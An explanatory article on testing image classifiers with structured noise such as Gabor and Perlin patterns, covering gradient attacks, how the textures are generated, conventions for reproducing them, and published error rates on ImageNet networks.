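# Gabor patterns and other structured noise as robustness tests for vision networks

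## What is structured noise, and how does testing with it differ from a gradient attack?

Structured noise is an image disturbance in which neighbouring pixels change together, so it looks like stripes, blobs or a woven texture instead of grain. Researchers add it to photographs to test how easily it misleads an image classifier, a neural network that names the object in a picture. Gabor noise, the most studied kind, is a field of short stripes that comes from computer graphics. A tester can generate a single Gabor pattern without knowing anything about the network, and that pattern may cause errors on a large share of a dataset. A gradient attack, the more usual test, uses the network's own gradients to compute a disturbance tailored to each image.

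### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a function that takes an image's pixel values and returns a score for each class. Its prediction is the class with the highest score. A colour image at 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values between 0 and 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. ImageNet, the collection of labelled web photographs used in much of this research, has 1,000 classes.

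A perturbation, written δ, is a grid of positive and negative changes, the same size as the image x. The tester adds δ to x, clips the sums to the range 0 to 255, and feeds the result to the network. Without a limit on δ, the tester could turn the cat into a bus, which would make the test pointless. The tester therefore limits the size of δ to a budget, ε, which requires a way to measure size.

The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. OpenAI's *Testing robustness against unforeseen adversaries* (2019) gives an example image in which no red, green or blue value changes by more than 32. A person still recognises the object, but a standard network misclassifies it with high confidence. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an L2 limit, a few pixels can change a lot if the rest change little.

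L2 figures look alarmingly big because the sum runs over so many values. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, allowed an L∞ norm of 10 or an L2 norm of 2,000, when the images themselves averaged about 250 and 50,000. Spread evenly over 150,528 values, an L2 norm of 2,000 is a change of only about 5 per value. (Some papers rescale pixels to run from 0 to 1, and a budget of 4/255 there is the same as 4 here.)

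### The attack on one image at a time

Once a budget is set, we can ask how much damage the worst perturbation within it would do. Trying every perturbation is impossible, because even if each value could only go up or down by ε, there would be 2 to the power of 150,528 patterns. The gradient of the network's loss provides a faster method. The loss is a number that grows as the score of the correct class falls, and because the network is differentiable, one can compute for every pixel value whether a slight increase would raise or lower it.

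Projected gradient descent (PGD) puts this to work. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for treating it as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. It goes as follows:

1. Start at a random point within the budget around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss for this image and its true label.
3. Move every pixel value by a small fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss.
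4. Project back into the budget: any value that has strayed more than ε from the original returns to the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2.

In symbols, with θ for the network's weights, y for the true label, α for the step size and Π for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

Take a single pixel value of 100, a budget of 8 and a step of 2. Suppose the random start puts it at 103. While the gradient stays positive the value climbs to 105, 107 and 109, at which point the projection returns it to 108. There it stays unless the gradient changes sign. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss, so the loss itself goes up.)

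A gradient attack tailors its perturbation to one image and one network, so the tester has to start again for each new image. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 200 steps per image, using a variation in which each attack steered the network towards a randomly chosen wrong class. At that rate, 5,000 images take a million gradient computations.

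PGD is also only an approximation to the worst case, because it climbs to a nearby peak of the loss and there may be higher ones. Mądry and colleagues checked this on two datasets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10, by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This is decent evidence that an attacker with gradients will not do much better. However, the researchers conceded that such methods might miss isolated, much worse perturbations, so although PGD is a hard test, passing it does not prove that a network is safe.

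Adversarial training defends a network by attacking it at each training step and then updating its weights on the attacked images. The aim is to find the weights that minimise the average worst-case loss, $\min_\theta \mathbb{E}\,[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)]$, with PGD approximating the inner maximum.

### From universal perturbations to textures

Testing with textures grew out of a different attack, in which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested whether a single pattern δ could fool a network on almost every image. Their algorithm goes through a set of images, updating the pattern as it goes. Whenever the pattern fails to change the network's answer on an image, the algorithm adds to the pattern the smallest further change that moves the image into another class, then projects the pattern back into the budget. After enough passes, the pattern fools the network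 on most of the set.

A universal perturbation also works on images outside the set used to compute it. With an L∞ budget of 10, patterns computed from 10,000 training images changed the predictions of six convolutional networks of the mid-2010s on 78% to 94% of the 50,000 validation images. Size alone does not explain this effect, because on one of those networks, CaffeNet, a universal perturbation with an L2 norm of 2,000 changed 85% of predictions, while a random perturbation with the same norm changed 10%.

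These universal perturbations, as the paper named them, formed recognisable visual patterns rather than grain. When the researchers shuffled the images and ran the algorithm again, they got a pattern that looked similar but was almost perpendicular to the old one (the normalised inner product of any two never exceeded 0.1). They argued that a perturbation that works on one image tends to work on many because the boundaries between classes run in related directions around different images. They did not explain why the perturbations form recognisable patterns.

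Co, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks*, thought these perturbations resembled procedural noise, the textures that graphics software generates from short formulas to give surfaces natural-looking detail. They guessed that the textures would do the same harm as the perturbations. If they were right, an attacker could draw a texture without using the network at all.

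*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019), a follow-up workshop paper, narrowed the guess to Gabor noise, based on visual likeness. Networks that learn from photographs develop filters that look like Gabor kernels, which are small patches of stripes that fade out towards the edge. The universal perturbations that Khrulkov and Oseledets computed against the first layers of a network also looked like Gabor noise. Visual likeness alone is weak evidence, but in both papers random Gabor patterns did far more harm than random grain at the same L∞ budget.

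### White noise and structured noise

To see what that comparison involves, one needs a more exact account of "grain" and "texture". In white noise, the value at each pixel is an independent draw, so one value gives no clue to its neighbour. In structured noise the values are correlated across space. Here is one row of eight pixels of each kind:

| Kind | Change to each pixel |
|---|---|
| White | +12, −12, −12, +12, −12, +12, +12, +12 |
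| Structured | +12, +12, +12, +12, −12, −12, −12, −12 |

Both rows have an L∞ norm of 12 and an L2 norm of about 34, and neither norm depends on the order of the values. The rows differ in the correlation between adjacent values, which match in three of the seven pairs in the white row and six of the seven in the structured one.

The power spectrum gives a fuller description. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves of different frequencies, and the spectrum gives the share of the row's energy (the sum of its squared values) at each frequency. In the structured row, 85% of the energy is at one cycle per row and 15% at three. The white row has about 6% at zero cycles, 38% at one, 12% at two, 38% at three and 6% at four. These shares are uneven because the row has only eight pixels. Over many draws they even out, since white noise has equal expected power at every frequency. In a whole image the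 waves also have orientations, so diagonal stripes appear as energy at one frequency and one angle.

The energy in photographs is spread unevenly across spatial frequencies. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) averaged the spectra of CIFAR-10 images and found the energy concentrated at low frequencies. The changes that fog or a loss of contrast makes to an image are also concentrated at low frequencies, whereas Gaussian noise is spread evenly across all frequencies.

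The same paper shows that the frequency of noise matters even when its size is fixed. The researchers took random noise, kept only its low or only its high frequencies, and rescaled every sample to the same L2 norm. Under noise from the lowest band, an ordinary network had less than half the error rate of two other networks, one trained on Gaussian noise and the other on adversarial examples. Under high-frequency noise, those two did much better than the ordinary network. A claim that a network is "robust to noise of size ε" should therefore also specify the noise's frequencies, since which of two networks looks more robust may depend on them.

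The spectrum also leaves out how the waves line up, so patterns with the same spectrum can look quite different. For example, Yin and colleagues made random noise with the average spectrum of fog, and training on it made a network worse at recognising objects in the fog images.

Co and colleagues compared Gabor noise with white noise in which every value is +ε or −ε, which gives the white noise the largest L2 norm possible within the L∞ budget. If a texture under the same budget does more harm, the extra harm must come from the arrangement of its pixels. Perturbations under the same budget can still differ in visibility, and Co and colleagues acknowledge that low-frequency patterns tend to be easier to see than high-frequency ones of the same norm.

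### Where the pattern comes from and how the tester picks it

"Structured" describes the family of patterns that the noise comes from, while "gradient" describes how the tester picks a pattern from a family. PGD searches over every pixel pattern within the budget, whereas the Gabor noise in the 2018 experiments has four adjustable parameters, including the width and direction of the stripes. A tester can also use gradients to choose a texture, or draw an arbitrary pixel pattern at random.

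A middle option is to search with queries. The tester tries a pattern, looks at the label the network returns, and uses the result to choose the next pattern. Co and colleagues did this with Bayesian optimisation, which keeps a statistical model of which parameters have worked so far. Their attack needed fewer than ten queries on average per success. The most query-efficient earlier method they cite, which searched over all pixels, took about 1,000 queries per image. A space with four dimensions is much easier to search than one with 150,000, but the search can never find a harmful pattern outside the chosen family.

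The Gabor attack of Kang and colleagues is at the gradient end because it follows the network's gradient to adjust the orientation, bandwidth and other properties of the stripes. In a rewritten version of that paper with the same title, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2023) instead optimise the sparse grid of points from which the noise is generated. Each version has its own benchmark, and both benchmarks are called ImageNet-UA. The random end also includes the common corruptions, which are standard sets of effects such as fog, blur and contrast change that a tester applies at graded severities without using information from the network.

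| How the tester picks the pattern | Any pixel pattern | A restricted family of textures or effects |
|---|---|---|
| Draws it at random | White noise | Random Gabor noise; most common corruptions |
| Searches with queries | Black-box attacks on single images | Procedural noise with Bayesian optimisation |
| Optimises it with gradients | PGD (one image at a time); universal perturbations (one pattern for many images) | Gradient-optimised Gabor attack |

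Moving down a column keeps the noise family the same but can change the result a good deal. Kaufmann and colleagues report that their attacks do moderate harm before optimisation, about as much as common corruptions, and cause large drops in accuracy after it. Kang and colleagues describe the effect of their random versions as minimal, whereas random Gabor noise did damage in the experiments of Co and colleagues. These findings do not necessarily conflict, because the two groups did not test the same noise at the same strength. The 2019 comparison by Kang and colleagues also relies on a few example images and on attacks that aim for one particular wrong class, so it cannot show how much harm a random texture does across a dataset.

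The budgets differ too. Co and colleagues use ε to limit the change to each pixel, with a value of 16 in the 2018 paper and 12 in the 2019 one. Kang and colleagues consider sizes from 6.25 to 3,200 for their Gabor attack, which cannot be pixel changes on a scale that ends at 255. In the 2023 version, the limit applies to the hidden variables that generate the texture. An ε from one of these tests therefore can't be converted directly into an ε from another, even when both tests are called Gabor.

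## How are Gabor patterns and related textures generated?

All Gabor tests are built from the Gabor kernel. They differ in how they combine kernels and in which parameters the tester or an optimiser can change. Lagae, Lefebvre, Drettakis and Dutré introduced Gabor noise to computer graphics in 2009 so that artists could set a texture's spectrum directly by choosing an orientation, a main frequency and a bandwidth. Co and colleagues note that Gabor noise gives more accurate control over the spectrum than other procedural noises and is quick to compute at any point.

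### The Gabor kernel

A Gabor kernel is a Gaussian envelope multiplied by a cosine wave. In the 2018 paper by Co and colleagues it has the form

$$g(x,y) = e^{-\pi\sigma^2(x^2+y^2)}\cos\Big[\frac{2\pi}{\lambda}(x\cos\omega + y\sin\omega)\Big]$$

where x and y are distances in pixels from the kernel's centre. The envelope equals 1 at the centre and falls towards 0 in every direction. The cosine repeats every λ pixels in the direction ω, so the stripes run at right angles to ω. The paper calls σ the width of the Gaussian, but in this formula the relation is inverse, and a larger σ makes a narrower patch.

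Take a wavelength λ of 8 pixels, an angle ω of 0 and a σ of 0.1, which corresponds to a Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 4 pixels. Along the row through the centre, the kernel has these values:

| Pixels from centre | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envelope | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Cosine | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
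| Kernel | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.53 | −0.60 | 0 | 0.13 | −0.01 |

Directly above and below the centre, the cosine stays at 1, so only the envelope changes. The pattern is a bright vertical bar with a dark bar on each side and a very faint bright bar beyond each dark one. A wider envelope would show more bars and concentrate the energy nearer a single frequency, while a very narrow one would leave a blob with its energy spread over many frequencies.

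### From one kernel to a field of stripes

To make Gabor noise, a program copies the kernel to many random places and adds up the copies:

1. Scatter points at random over the image.
2. Centre a kernel on each point. The general formula allows every kernel its own width, wavelength, angle and weight, but Co and colleagues give them all the same values, which makes the texture uniform.
3. Add up the kernels wherever they overlap.
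4. Even out the contrast across the pattern.
5. Rescale the pattern so that its largest value, positive or negative, equals the budget ε.
6. Add the pattern to the photograph and clip the sums to the range 0 to 255.

Step 4 is included because overlapping kernels reinforce each other in some places and cancel in others. When two of the example kernels are 8 pixels apart along a row, their crests coincide, and the sum at either centre is 1.13. At 4 pixels apart, the crest of one meets the trough of the other, and the sum is only 0.40. Blender's *Nodes*, a proposal for adding Gabor noise to the 3D graphics program Blender, describes the noise as basically the sine of a phase multiplied by an intensity, and notes that it has low contrast.

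Uneven contrast is a bigger problem in a robustness test than on a textured surface, because the perturbation budget, ε, limits the largest value in the pattern. If the strongest peak in the raw sum is 3 and a typical peak is 1, rescaling the pattern to an ε of 12 brings the typical peak to only 4, so most of the image receives a third of the perturbation that the budget allows.

In 2016, Neyret and Heitz published a method for controlling these contrast oscillations. It uses the spectrum of the variance, which describes how local contrast varies across the pattern. In essence, the method divides each pixel by an estimate of the contrast around it, which raises weak regions to the level of strong ones. Co and colleagues normalise their Gabor noise this way and report "min-max oscillations", meaning that the stripes oscillate fully between the lowest and highest values.

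In the example, an ε of 12 adds 12 to pixel values at the crests and subtracts 12 at the troughs. If the tester adds the formula's single value at each position equally to red, green and blue, the stripes are light and dark rather than coloured. Clipping weakens the stripes in the brightest and darkest parts of a photograph, because a pixel value of 250, for example, can rise by only 5 before reaching the maximum of 255.

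On an image 224 pixels wide, the finished pattern has about 28 pairs of light and dark vertical stripes, which waver, break off and fork where neighbouring kernels are out of phase. Before the contrast correction, the pattern's energy lies in the same part of the spectrum as a single kernel's. This part consists of a patch centred on 28 horizontal cycles per image and the mirror-image patch that every real-valued pattern has. About two thirds of the energy lies between 22 and 34 horizontal cycles. Setting ω to 45° would move both patches onto a diagonal without changing their distance from the centre of the spectrum.

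The same wavelength λ produces finer stripes, relative to the objects in the picture, when the input image is larger. A wavelength of 8 pixels gives 28 cycles across a 224-pixel image and about 37 across a 299-pixel one. Of the four architectures that Co and colleagues tested, Inception v3 and Inception ResNet v2 take 299-pixel images and the other two take 224-pixel images.

So far all the stripes run in one direction. The 2018 paper adds a whole-number parameter ξ that controls isotropy, the degree to which a texture looks alike in every direction:

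$$S(x,y) = \frac{1}{\xi}\sum_{n=1}^{\xi}\sum_i g\Big(x-x_i,\,y-y_i;\,\sigma,\lambda,\omega+\frac{n\pi}{\xi}\Big)$$

With ξ = 1, the pattern has one set of stripes. With ξ = 2, a second set crosses the first at right angles and the texture looks woven. With ξ = 4, there are stripes every 45°. At ξ = 12, the largest value in the experiments, the directions are only 15° apart and the pattern breaks up into blotches with no clear orientation. Its energy forms a ring in the spectrum, still about 28 cycles from the centre in the example. Co and colleagues saw negligible change above ξ = 12.

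### Perlin noise and the sine colour map

Gabor noise is a kind of sparse convolution noise, which is made by convolving an image of scattered dots with a kernel, placing a copy of the kernel at each dot. Perlin noise is a kind of lattice gradient noise, which interpolates between random values or slopes on a regular grid. Ken Perlin developed Perlin noise to give computer graphics natural-looking textures, and film studios still use it. Co and colleagues left out a third kind of noise, in which a program makes the images in advance and stores them, because of the memory it requires.

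The method assigns a random direction to every corner of a square grid. Each corner defines a ramp, which is zero at the corner and rises along the corner's direction. To find the noise at a point, a program evaluates the ramps of the four surrounding corners and blends them using the weight

$$s(t) = 6t^5 - 15t^4 + 10t^3$$

where t runs from 0 to 1 across the cell. This curve is flat at both ends, so neighbouring cells join without a visible crease. In one dimension, suppose the left end of a cell has a slope of +1 and the right end a slope of −1. A quarter of the way across, the left ramp has reached 0.25 and the right ramp stands at 0.75. Since s(0.25) is about 0.10, the blend is 0.25 + 0.10 × 0.50, or 0.30.

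A single grid produces soft hills and hollows of roughly one size. For finer detail, the program adds further layers, or octaves, each on a grid half as coarse as the one before. With a first grid of 64 pixels, four octaves have cells of 64, 32, 16 and 8 pixels. Graphics programs often make the finer layers fainter, but the formula in the 2018 paper adds every octave at full strength:

$$S(x,y)=\sum_{n=1}^{\Omega} p\Big(\frac{2^{n-1}x}{\lambda_x},\,\frac{2^{n-1}y}{\lambda_y}\Big)$$

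Here p is the basic noise, Ω is the number of octaves (1 to 4 in the experiments), and λx and λy set the cell size in each direction. Unequal cell sizes stretch the texture.

The last step passes the result, p, through a sine, C(p) = sin(2πφp), which turns a long, gradual shift from dark to light into alternating bands. The sine completes a full cycle every time p rises by 1/φ. If p rises from 0 to 0.5 over 32 pixels and φ is 8, the sine goes through four cycles, producing four light and four dark bands, each 4 pixels wide. The change from lightest to darkest is smooth, but it happens within 4 pixels, so it looks like a sharp edge.

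The bands follow lines of equal value in the noise. They are closer together where the noise changes faster, so the texture resembles marble or wood grain. Unlike one-directional Gabor noise, it has energy at many frequencies and orientations.

Co and colleagues also tried swapping the finishing steps for Gabor and Perlin noise. Applying the sine colour map to Gabor noise obscured the structure of its kernels, and normalising the variance of Perlin noise left flat images with few edges. They call a pattern "high-frequency" when its edges are close together in the image, which differs from frequency in a power spectrum. A pattern of widely spaced bands with sharp edges is low-frequency in their sense but still has some spectral energy at high frequencies.

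### Gratings, simplex and Worley noise

The simplest striped pattern is a Fourier grating, a single wave that covers the whole image:

$$\delta(x,y)=\varepsilon\cos\Big(\frac{2\pi}{N}(ux+vy)+\theta\Big)$$

N is the width of the image in pixels, u and v are the numbers of cycles across and down, and θ shifts the stripes sideways. When u and v are whole numbers, all the energy lies at one point of the spectrum and its mirror image. With u = 28 and v = 0, the stripes have the same wavelength as in the Gabor example but are perfectly regular and unbroken. A tester can step u and v through their range and record the error rate at each setting to map which frequencies and orientations cause errors. Gabor noise covers a range of nearby frequencies and orientations at once. A grating also doesn't fully use an L∞ budget, since a sine wave of height ε has half the energy of a pattern whose every value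 is +ε or −ε.

Simplex noise is Perlin's later variation on his method. In two dimensions it replaces the square grid with triangles, so each point depends on three corners instead of four, and the texture shows fewer traces of the grid. Worley noise scatters points over the image and gives each pixel a value based on its distance to the nearest point, which produces rounded cells like pebbles or reptile skin. The values form sharp ridges where the nearest point changes, and these ridges spread the energy over a wide range of frequencies. Neither texture has a preferred direction unless the tester stretches it.

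### The differentiable attack in ImageNet-UA

A tester who draws Gabor noise at random chooses the parameters and accepts the resulting pattern. The Gabor attack in both versions of ImageNet-UA instead makes the generation procedure differentiable. The loss depends on the pixels, and the pixels depend on latent variables, the hidden numbers from which the texture is generated, so the chain rule gives the effect of each latent variable on the loss. PGD then adjusts the latent variables rather than individual pixels.

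In the 2019 version, as Kang and colleagues describe it, the optimiser changes the kernels themselves. Changing a kernel's orientation turns the stripes, and changing its bandwidth alters how many fit into each patch. The method includes Co and colleagues' variance normalisation. For every distortion size, the step size is √(0.001 / number of steps), which is about 0.0022 in a 200-step evaluation and 0.01 in the 10-step attack used for training.

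The same description is ambiguous, however, because the optimisation in it also begins from a sparse random matrix, which is a natural starting point for a map of scattered kernel weights but an odd one for a handful of angles and widths. The 2019 program may therefore already have optimised a map of weights, as the later version does. Confirming this would require reading the attack's source file.

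The 2023 version by Kaufmann and colleagues is explicit that the latent variables are the entries of a sparse tensor, a grid of numbers that is zero almost everywhere. Each nonzero entry sets the strength of the kernel at that position. Leaving aside any normalisation, the pattern P and the gradient for one strength w are

$$P(x,y)=\sum_i w_i\,g(x-x_i,\,y-y_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial L}{\partial P(x,y)}\,g(x-x_i,\,y-y_i)$$

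The second formula compares the kernel at point i with the network's pixel-by-pixel gradient there. If the gradient's stripes match the kernel's, the attack raises the kernel's strength. If they match with light and dark reversed, it lowers the strength, below zero if necessary. A negative strength swaps the kernel's light and dark bars. If the kernels stay fixed, the attack can rearrange the stripes but cannot change their angle or wavelength. An attack on the kernel parameters could change both.

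Kaufmann and colleagues limit each latent value to 0.02, 0.04 or 0.06 for low, medium and high distortion on ImageNet, and run 100 optimisation steps of size 0.0025. At the medium setting, a value can move from one limit to the other in 32 steps, which leaves the optimiser enough steps to change direction. Their fractional Brownian motion attack, one of eleven extra attacks outside the main score, overlays several layers of Perlin noise and optimises the random directions at the grid corners over 30 steps.

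### Conventions to check before reproducing a pattern

The published formulas are not enough to reproduce the Gabor patterns in either paper by Co and colleagues. The two papers define some symbols differently, and some of the definitions conflict with the values used in the experiments.

| | 2018 paper | 2019 workshop paper |
|---|---|---|
| λ | Wavelength, up to the side of the image | "Frequency", drawn from 1.5 to 9 |
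| σ | "Width", up to the side of the image | "Width", drawn from 1.5 to 9 |
| ω | 0 to 2π | 0 to π |
| Directions | ξ from 1 to 12 | One |
| κ | Not used | "Magnitude" in the formula, then a kernel size of 23 |

The difference in ω is harmless, because turning a kernel by half a circle gives the same kernel. The difference in λ matters a good deal. In the workshop paper, Co and colleagues write the wave as cos[2πλ(x cos ω + y sin ω)], which makes λ a number of cycles per pixel. With λ = 2 and ω = 0, that cosine equals 1 at every whole pixel and the stripes vanish. The values from 1.5 to 9 only make sense as wavelengths in pixels, and the same paper observes that λ corresponds to the thickness of the bands. (It also reports lower sensitivity for λ below 0.3, a value outside the range from which it draws.)

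Even if the values are read as wavelengths, the lowest ones are a problem because a pixel grid cannot show stripes less than 2 pixels apart. At ω = 0, a wave with a period of 1.5 pixels takes the values 1, −0.5, −0.5, 1 at successive pixels, so it appears as a pattern with a period of 3 pixels.

The printed formula for σ fails a similar check. With σ = 1.5, the envelope falls below a thousandth just one pixel from the centre, so the kernel is a dot with no stripes. Co and colleagues generated their kernels with OpenCV, an open-source image-processing library, and in such code σ is usually the standard deviation in pixels. If σ is read that way, values from 1.5 to 9 give patches of a sensible size. Dividing 0.4 by the standard deviation gives the σ of the printed formula, so a standard deviation of 4 pixels becomes 0.1, as in the example above.

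The kernel size also affects the pattern. A window of 23 by 23 pixels reaches only 11 pixels from the centre, where a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 9 pixels is still at 47% of its height, so the window cuts off wide envelopes well before they fade. The example code that Co and colleagues released with the workshop paper is a safer guide than either formula. A quick check is to draw a single kernel with the code and measure the distance between crests.

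Another problem is that the 2019 ImageNet-UA code depends on old software. The installation instructions from Kang and colleagues specify version 1.01 of PyTorch, the library that runs the networks. Ecosyste.ms' *ddkang/advex-uar issues and pull requests*, an index of reports about the code, lists a proposed change titled "Fix Gabor attack for PyTorch >=1.7". The entry is closed, so the maintainers may have either accepted or rejected the fix. Another entry is a complaint that the robustness of the trained models does not match the paper.

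Anyone running the Gabor attack on a newer PyTorch version should check the patterns it produces before trusting an accuracy figure. Kang and colleagues provide trained networks and reference accuracies for six Gabor sizes, from 84.0% at size 6.25 down to 14.6% at size 1,600. If a new installation gives very different accuracies for the same networks and attack settings, the noise generator is one of the first things to check.

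## How much harm does randomly drawn structured noise do?

In a 2019 workshop paper by Co and colleagues, a typical random Gabor pattern changed between a third and just over half of convolutional networks' predictions, while white noise under the same perturbation budget changed 13% to 26%. Their 2018 paper, which used a larger budget and more kinds of noise, had similar results. All the image classifiers in the two papers date from 2014 to 2017, so these results describe older models.

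### A thousand random Gabor patterns

For the workshop paper, Co and colleagues drew 1,000 Gabor patterns at random and added each one to the same 5,000 ImageNet photographs, with ε set to 12. They did the same with 1,000 patterns of white noise. For every pattern they counted the images on which the network's prediction differed from its prediction for the clean photograph. Each pattern therefore has its own universal evasion rate, and the 1,000 rates form a distribution:

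| Network | White noise, median | Gabor, first quartile | Gabor, median | Gabor, third quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 21.0% | 49.3% | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.8% | 44.3% | 46.8% | 50.1% |
| Inception v3 | 13.2% | 32.8% | 34.9% | 36.9% |

White noise has only one column because its first and third quartiles are never more than half a point apart. White noise patterns are statistically much alike, while Gabor patterns can differ in wavelength, width and direction.

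The ranking of the networks depends on the type of noise. ResNet-50 is more sensitive than VGG-19 to white noise but less sensitive to Gabor noise, so someone who tested only white noise would wrongly expect VGG-19 to be more robust to Gabor noise.

A count of changed predictions can exaggerate the effect of a perturbation, since a tiny change in the scores can flip a close call. Co and colleagues therefore also measured the largest change in any class's probability for each image and averaged it over the images. On VGG-19, the average was 39.1 percentage points for the median Gabor pattern, far more than is needed to flip a close call, and 13.9 for white noise.

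### Errors at a larger budget

The 2018 paper raises ε to 16 and counts errors against the true label instead of changed predictions. Co and colleagues again used 5,000 photographs, with 1,000 Gabor patterns, 1,000 Perlin patterns and 10,000 patterns of white noise. Inception v3 misclassifies 22.3% of the photographs when they are clean. With noise, its error rates were as follows:

| Noise | Weakest pattern | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile | Strongest pattern |
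|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 26.0% | 26.8% | 27.0% | 27.1% | 27.9% |
| Gabor | 24.7% | 39.9% | 49.1% | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Perlin | 26.4% | 47.2% | 57.7% | 63.7% | 73.2% |

White noise adds less than 5 percentage points to the error rate on clean images, while the median Perlin pattern adds about 35. Harm also varies very widely within each texture. The weakest Gabor pattern did less harm than any of the 10,000 white-noise patterns, and the strongest caused errors on more than 60% of images. On some networks, most clearly Inception ResNet v2, the Gabor patterns fell into two distinct groups, one harmful and one fairly harmless. A result from a single random pattern is therefore nearly uninformative unless the tester also reports the pattern's parameters.

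The figure for Inception v3 is 34.9% in the workshop paper and 49.1% here, but the two aren't directly comparable, so the difference doesn't isolate the effect of the larger budget. The 49.1% includes photographs that the network gets wrong without any noise, while the 34.9% includes changes from one wrong answer to another. The two papers also drew their patterns from different parameter ranges.

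Patterns that harm one network tend to harm the others. In the 2018 paper, the networks' error rates under the same patterns had correlations of at least 0.80. One Perlin pattern caused errors on 86.7% of images with VGG-19, 77.4% with ResNet-50, 73.2% with Inception v3 and 58.2% with Inception ResNet v2. In the workshop paper, the ten Gabor patterns that changed the most predictions on VGG-19 (about 70%) also ranked in the top quarter for the other two networks, although they changed only 38% to 39% of predictions on Inception v3. An attacker could therefore choose a pattern on one network and use it on another. Co and colleagues attribute the overlap to what the networks share, including their training photographs and convolutional layers, so the same patterns may not transfer to a different kind of model.

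### One pattern for all images, or any pattern for each

The input-specific evasion rate is instead the share of images on which at least one of the tested patterns causes an error. It is much higher, because an image counts if any one of the 1,000 patterns succeeds.

| Noise added | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean error) | 29.4% | 25.9% | 22.3% | 20.1% |
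| White, 10,000 patterns | 57.1% | 55.7% | 46.8% | 38.7% |
| Gabor, 1,000 patterns | 97.7% | 96.2% | 89.2% | 81.1% |
| Perlin, 1,000 patterns | 98.3% | 96.3% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

The 98.3% in this table is the share of images on which at least one pattern fooled VGG-19, so any single pattern may fool it on fewer. The rate grows with the number of patterns tried. With Inception v3, no single white pattern caused errors on more than 27.9% of images, but at least one of the 10,000 did so on 46.8%. The comparison between kinds of noise still holds, since the textures caused errors on far more images with a tenth as many attempts.

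Co and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, counting an error only when the correct class fell out of the network's top five predictions. Perlin noise caused such errors on 92.6% of images with VGG-19 and 66.4% with Inception ResNet v2, compared with 28.0% and 13.2% for white noise.

### Some images almost always fail and others almost never

Images differ greatly in their risk of failing under a random pattern, so a universal evasion rate of 35% doesn't mean that each image has about a 35% chance of failing. Co and colleagues calculated, for each image, the share of the 1,000 Gabor patterns that changed the prediction. They found two large groups, one near 0% and the other near 100%, with the remaining images spread fairly evenly between them.

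On Inception v3, a quarter of the images changed class under at most 0.3% of the patterns, and another quarter changed under at least 65.6%. The corresponding figures for VGG-19 are 18.4% and 90.0%. On all three networks, about 60% of the images almost never changed class under white noise.

The same two groups appear in the 2018 paper, where the sensitive group includes photographs that the network misclassifies even without noise. Such photographs can't explain the split in the workshop paper, because it compares each prediction for a noisy image with the network's prediction for the clean image.

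Largely the same images are also vulnerable to both textures. Within each network, the correlation between an image's sensitivity to Gabor noise and its sensitivity to Perlin noise is between 0.89 and 0.92. Across networks, the correlation is at least 0.79 among the Inception models but as low as 0.56 when one of the pair is VGG-19 or ResNet-50. The score therefore depends on the choice of images as well as the choice of patterns, and drawing more patterns does little to compensate for a small or unusual set of images.

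### Wavelength, width and direction

Of the four Gabor parameters in the 2018 paper, only the wavelength λ was clearly correlated with the error rate. Longer wavelengths did more harm, with a correlation of at least 0.52 on every network. For the kernel's width, its angle and the number of stripe directions, the correlation was at most 0.16. Vertical stripes, for example, were about as harmful as diagonal ones.

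The workshop paper agrees about width and angle but found at most a weak effect of wavelength. This is probably because it covers a much narrower range, from 1.5 to 9 pixels. The 2018 paper allows any wavelength up to the side of the image, so on a 299-pixel image only about 3% of uniform draws would be as short as 9 pixels. The two experiments hardly overlap, and both results can be right: wavelength may matter little among fine stripes and a good deal between fine and broad ones. (The stripes in the broad patterns may be shorter than λ suggests, because a kernel window narrower than the wave cuts it off.)

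Perlin noise shows the opposite trend. On the networks without adversarial training, patterns did more harm when the sine colour map had a higher frequency φ, which puts the bands closer together. Patterns with more octaves, which add detail, did somewhat less harm, and the size of the grid cells made little difference.

The results contradict each other less than they seem to, because λ sets one wavelength for the whole Gabor pattern, while φ produces Perlin bands that are closer together where the underlying noise is steeper. With a φ of 36, if the noise rises by 0.5 over 60 pixels, that stretch contains 18 bright and dark cycles of about 3 pixels each. Near a peak in the noise, where it might rise by only 0.05 over the same distance, each cycle is about 33 pixels long. A high φ therefore produces both fine and broad bands in the same image, and we can't tell from the correlation alone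 which of them cause the errors.

A test with a median filter suggests that fine bands matter more in Perlin noise than in Gabor noise. The filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbours, which removes thin details. Co and colleagues retrained Inception v3 with this filter applied to its input. Across noise budgets from 4 to 16, the average and median error rates fell by 13.2 to 16.9 percentage points under Perlin noise but by only 7.2 to 10.8 under Gabor noise.

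### Where the wrong answers go

Co and colleagues checked whether a network mistakes stripes for a striped object, in which case most of its errors should go to a few classes such as "window screen". For each pattern, they found the most common wrong class. That class accounted for at most 9% of the images for about 90% of the Gabor patterns, and at most 10% for about 80% of the Perlin patterns.

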